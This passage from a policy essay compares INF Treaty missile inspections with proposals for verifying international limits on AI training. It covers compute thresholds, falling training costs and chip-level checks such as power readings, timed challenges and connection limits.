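*C = k* log *F + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computing and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The central estimates were 0.168 for *k* and an annual rise of 0.297 in *b*. After a year's rise in *b*, a developer can reach the same *C* with about one-sixth as many operations, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

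The estimate is very uncertain. It depends heavily on *k*, for which Ho and colleagues had enough data from only three families of models. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year. The draft treaty uses an older estimate of three. The table shows what the two central figures would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed at threefold improvement a year | Operations needed at sixfold improvement a year |
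|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

The same capability would fall below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban during the third year at the faster rate, or during the fifth at the slower rate. Inspectors could then enforce the numerical limit perfectly without preventing what it was meant to prevent.

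Scher and colleagues would lower the limits when necessary and also ban research into better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The INF Treaty offers no precedent for such a ban, because it prohibited the production and testing of certain missiles but did not restrict what rocket engineers could study.

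In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied new evidence of the problem. It had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Many regulatory proposals had used 10²⁶ as the threshold for special scrutiny. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that this threshold could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

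*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest might have used more computing, and that the outcome depends on how much the most dangerous abilities require. That is a fair point, but it is reassuring only for now if that amount keeps falling.

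Developers have considered measuring the models themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

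INF inspectors could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 by its second stage, even though the first stages were alike. Nobody has found an equally reliable measurement for AI models.

### Can inspectors measure AI at all?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the INF neutron detector to explain why AI is harder to verify. Trained experts could compare the detector's physical reading with an objective standard. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain models by studying their internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough to gain general acceptance among experts.

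Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

No instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous, but the neutron detector used under the INF Treaty only helped inspectors identify missiles that the two governments had already decided to ban. It did not measure how dangerous they were, and the SS-25 was legal even though it was at least as destructive as the banned SS-20. Inspectors can also take physical measurements in a data centre, including the number of chips, the electricity they use and the data that passes between them. However, there is no agreed and lasting connection between those quantities and the models that governments want to prevent.

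Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing verification techniques. The INF record partly supports this. Inspectors could open a canister to resolve a suspicious neutron reading, or to partly make up for the missing X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Inspectors could likewise count AI chips until the chips can securely report their own location.

Access is a less complete substitute when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. An inspector with a torch could see an SS-25's three stages, but nobody can identify a training run by looking at a rack of chips. The inspector would need the operator's code and records, and some way to tell whether they were genuine. Sharing these would expose far more than opening a canister did, and governments have withdrawn demands for access once the other side agreed to them, as the United States did in 1987.

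### Learning enough without learning too much

The neutron and X-ray checks worked because each let inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing most of the missile's design. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements have the same aim.

| Check | What inspectors learn | What the host keeps secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF neutron count | Whether a canister's readings match an SS-25's | Details of the warhead's design | Identifies the missile only indirectly |
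| INF X-ray image | The length of one stage | The centre of the rocket motor | Depends on a working machine |
| Power readings | How hard the chips are working | Code, data and weights | An operator may be able to disguise the work |
| Timed challenge to a random chip | Whether the chip seems busy | The content of its work | Does not show what it is busy with |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the result matches the record | Code and data, if the computers used are secure | Needs computers that both sides trust |
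| Limit on outside connections | That a group of chips cannot exchange data quickly with others | Everything it computes | The group can still train a model alone |

Power readings are the closest equivalent to the neutron count, in which inspectors compared each missile with earlier readings from confirmed SS-25s. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a host could similarly show inspectors its code temporarily so that they can record what known kinds of work look like from outside. This comparison would be less reliable because a programmer can change a training run in many ways, perhaps including how much power it uses, whereas the Soviets could not easily have rearranged an SS-20's warheads to resemble an SS-25's. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would have difficulty identifying work from power use alone if a state was trying to deceive them.

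Belfield describes the timed challenge, which lets an auditor check a randomly chosen chip without seeing its work. The auditor sends the chip a mathematical puzzle. If the answer is late, the chip may have been busy with an undeclared training run.

Repeating part of a job would reveal more about whether the operator's records were true, but it would have to be done on computers that neither side could use to steal or falsify anything. Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the unsolved problems, along with developing tests that can detect data invented to fool the inspectors. INF teams faced a simpler version of the first problem with their neutron detectors, which both sides also had to trust.

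Limiting connections may be the most practical of these ideas because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection could carry text, so people could still use an existing model, but it would be too slow for the much larger exchanges needed to train a model across many such groups of chips.

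The value of this check depends on the limit it is meant to enforce. If the draft treaty's estimate is right, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations on their own in about 12 weeks, but would need about 24 years to reach 10²⁶. The connection limit would therefore be effective against the largest training runs but not against those just large enough for the draft treaty to ban.

According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. INF inspectors relied very little on such sources. The SS-23 case suggests that AI inspectors should not neglect them, because political change in Eastern Europe exposed missiles that years of inspection had missed.

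The long wait for the X-ray machine at Votkinsk indicates that an AI agreement relying on unfinished equipment would need to give inspectors extra access until the equipment worked. The agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the host was hiding.

### Companies with secrets

At Magna, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a private company without entering its plant. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would often need to go inside, and the secrets there could help both a foreign government and a commercial rival.

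METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be even when the company cooperates. METR, an independent research organisation, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least tell readers about the removal. Under the INF Treaty, the host could add comments to an inspection report but could not delete the inspectors' findings, although the report normally stayed confidential between the two governments.

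Those two arrangements suggest a possible compromise in which inspectors give governments a full report and the public sees a shorter one. But a company would then have to trust a foreign government with its secrets, and a leading AI developer would have much more to lose than Hercules did.

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This resembles resident monitoring in some ways, but Anthropic is offering the access voluntarily, whereas the Soviet Union could not send the Americans home from Votkinsk simply because it had changed its mind.

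### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any binding international limit on AI training, and no country had the right to send inspectors to count chips in another country's data centres. Existing rules were mostly domestic or regional, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, which use the amount of computing to help decide which models need more scrutiny. Several governments had also set up institutes to test AI models and linked them in an international network, but neither the rules nor the institutes provided verification between rivals.

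Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They proposed starting with measures that make each side's activities more visible and adding limits later. Fujimoto and Benz also doubt that governments are ready for AI arms control, and recommend beginning with openness about military AI.

Arms control in Europe followed a similar order. The Stockholm Document let inspectors observe military exercises but did not require any country to reduce its army, and the Soviet Union accepted it fifteen months before signing the INF Treaty. A first AI agreement could be equally modest and, for instance, let the United States and China count the chips in a few of each other's data centres before either promised to limit anything.
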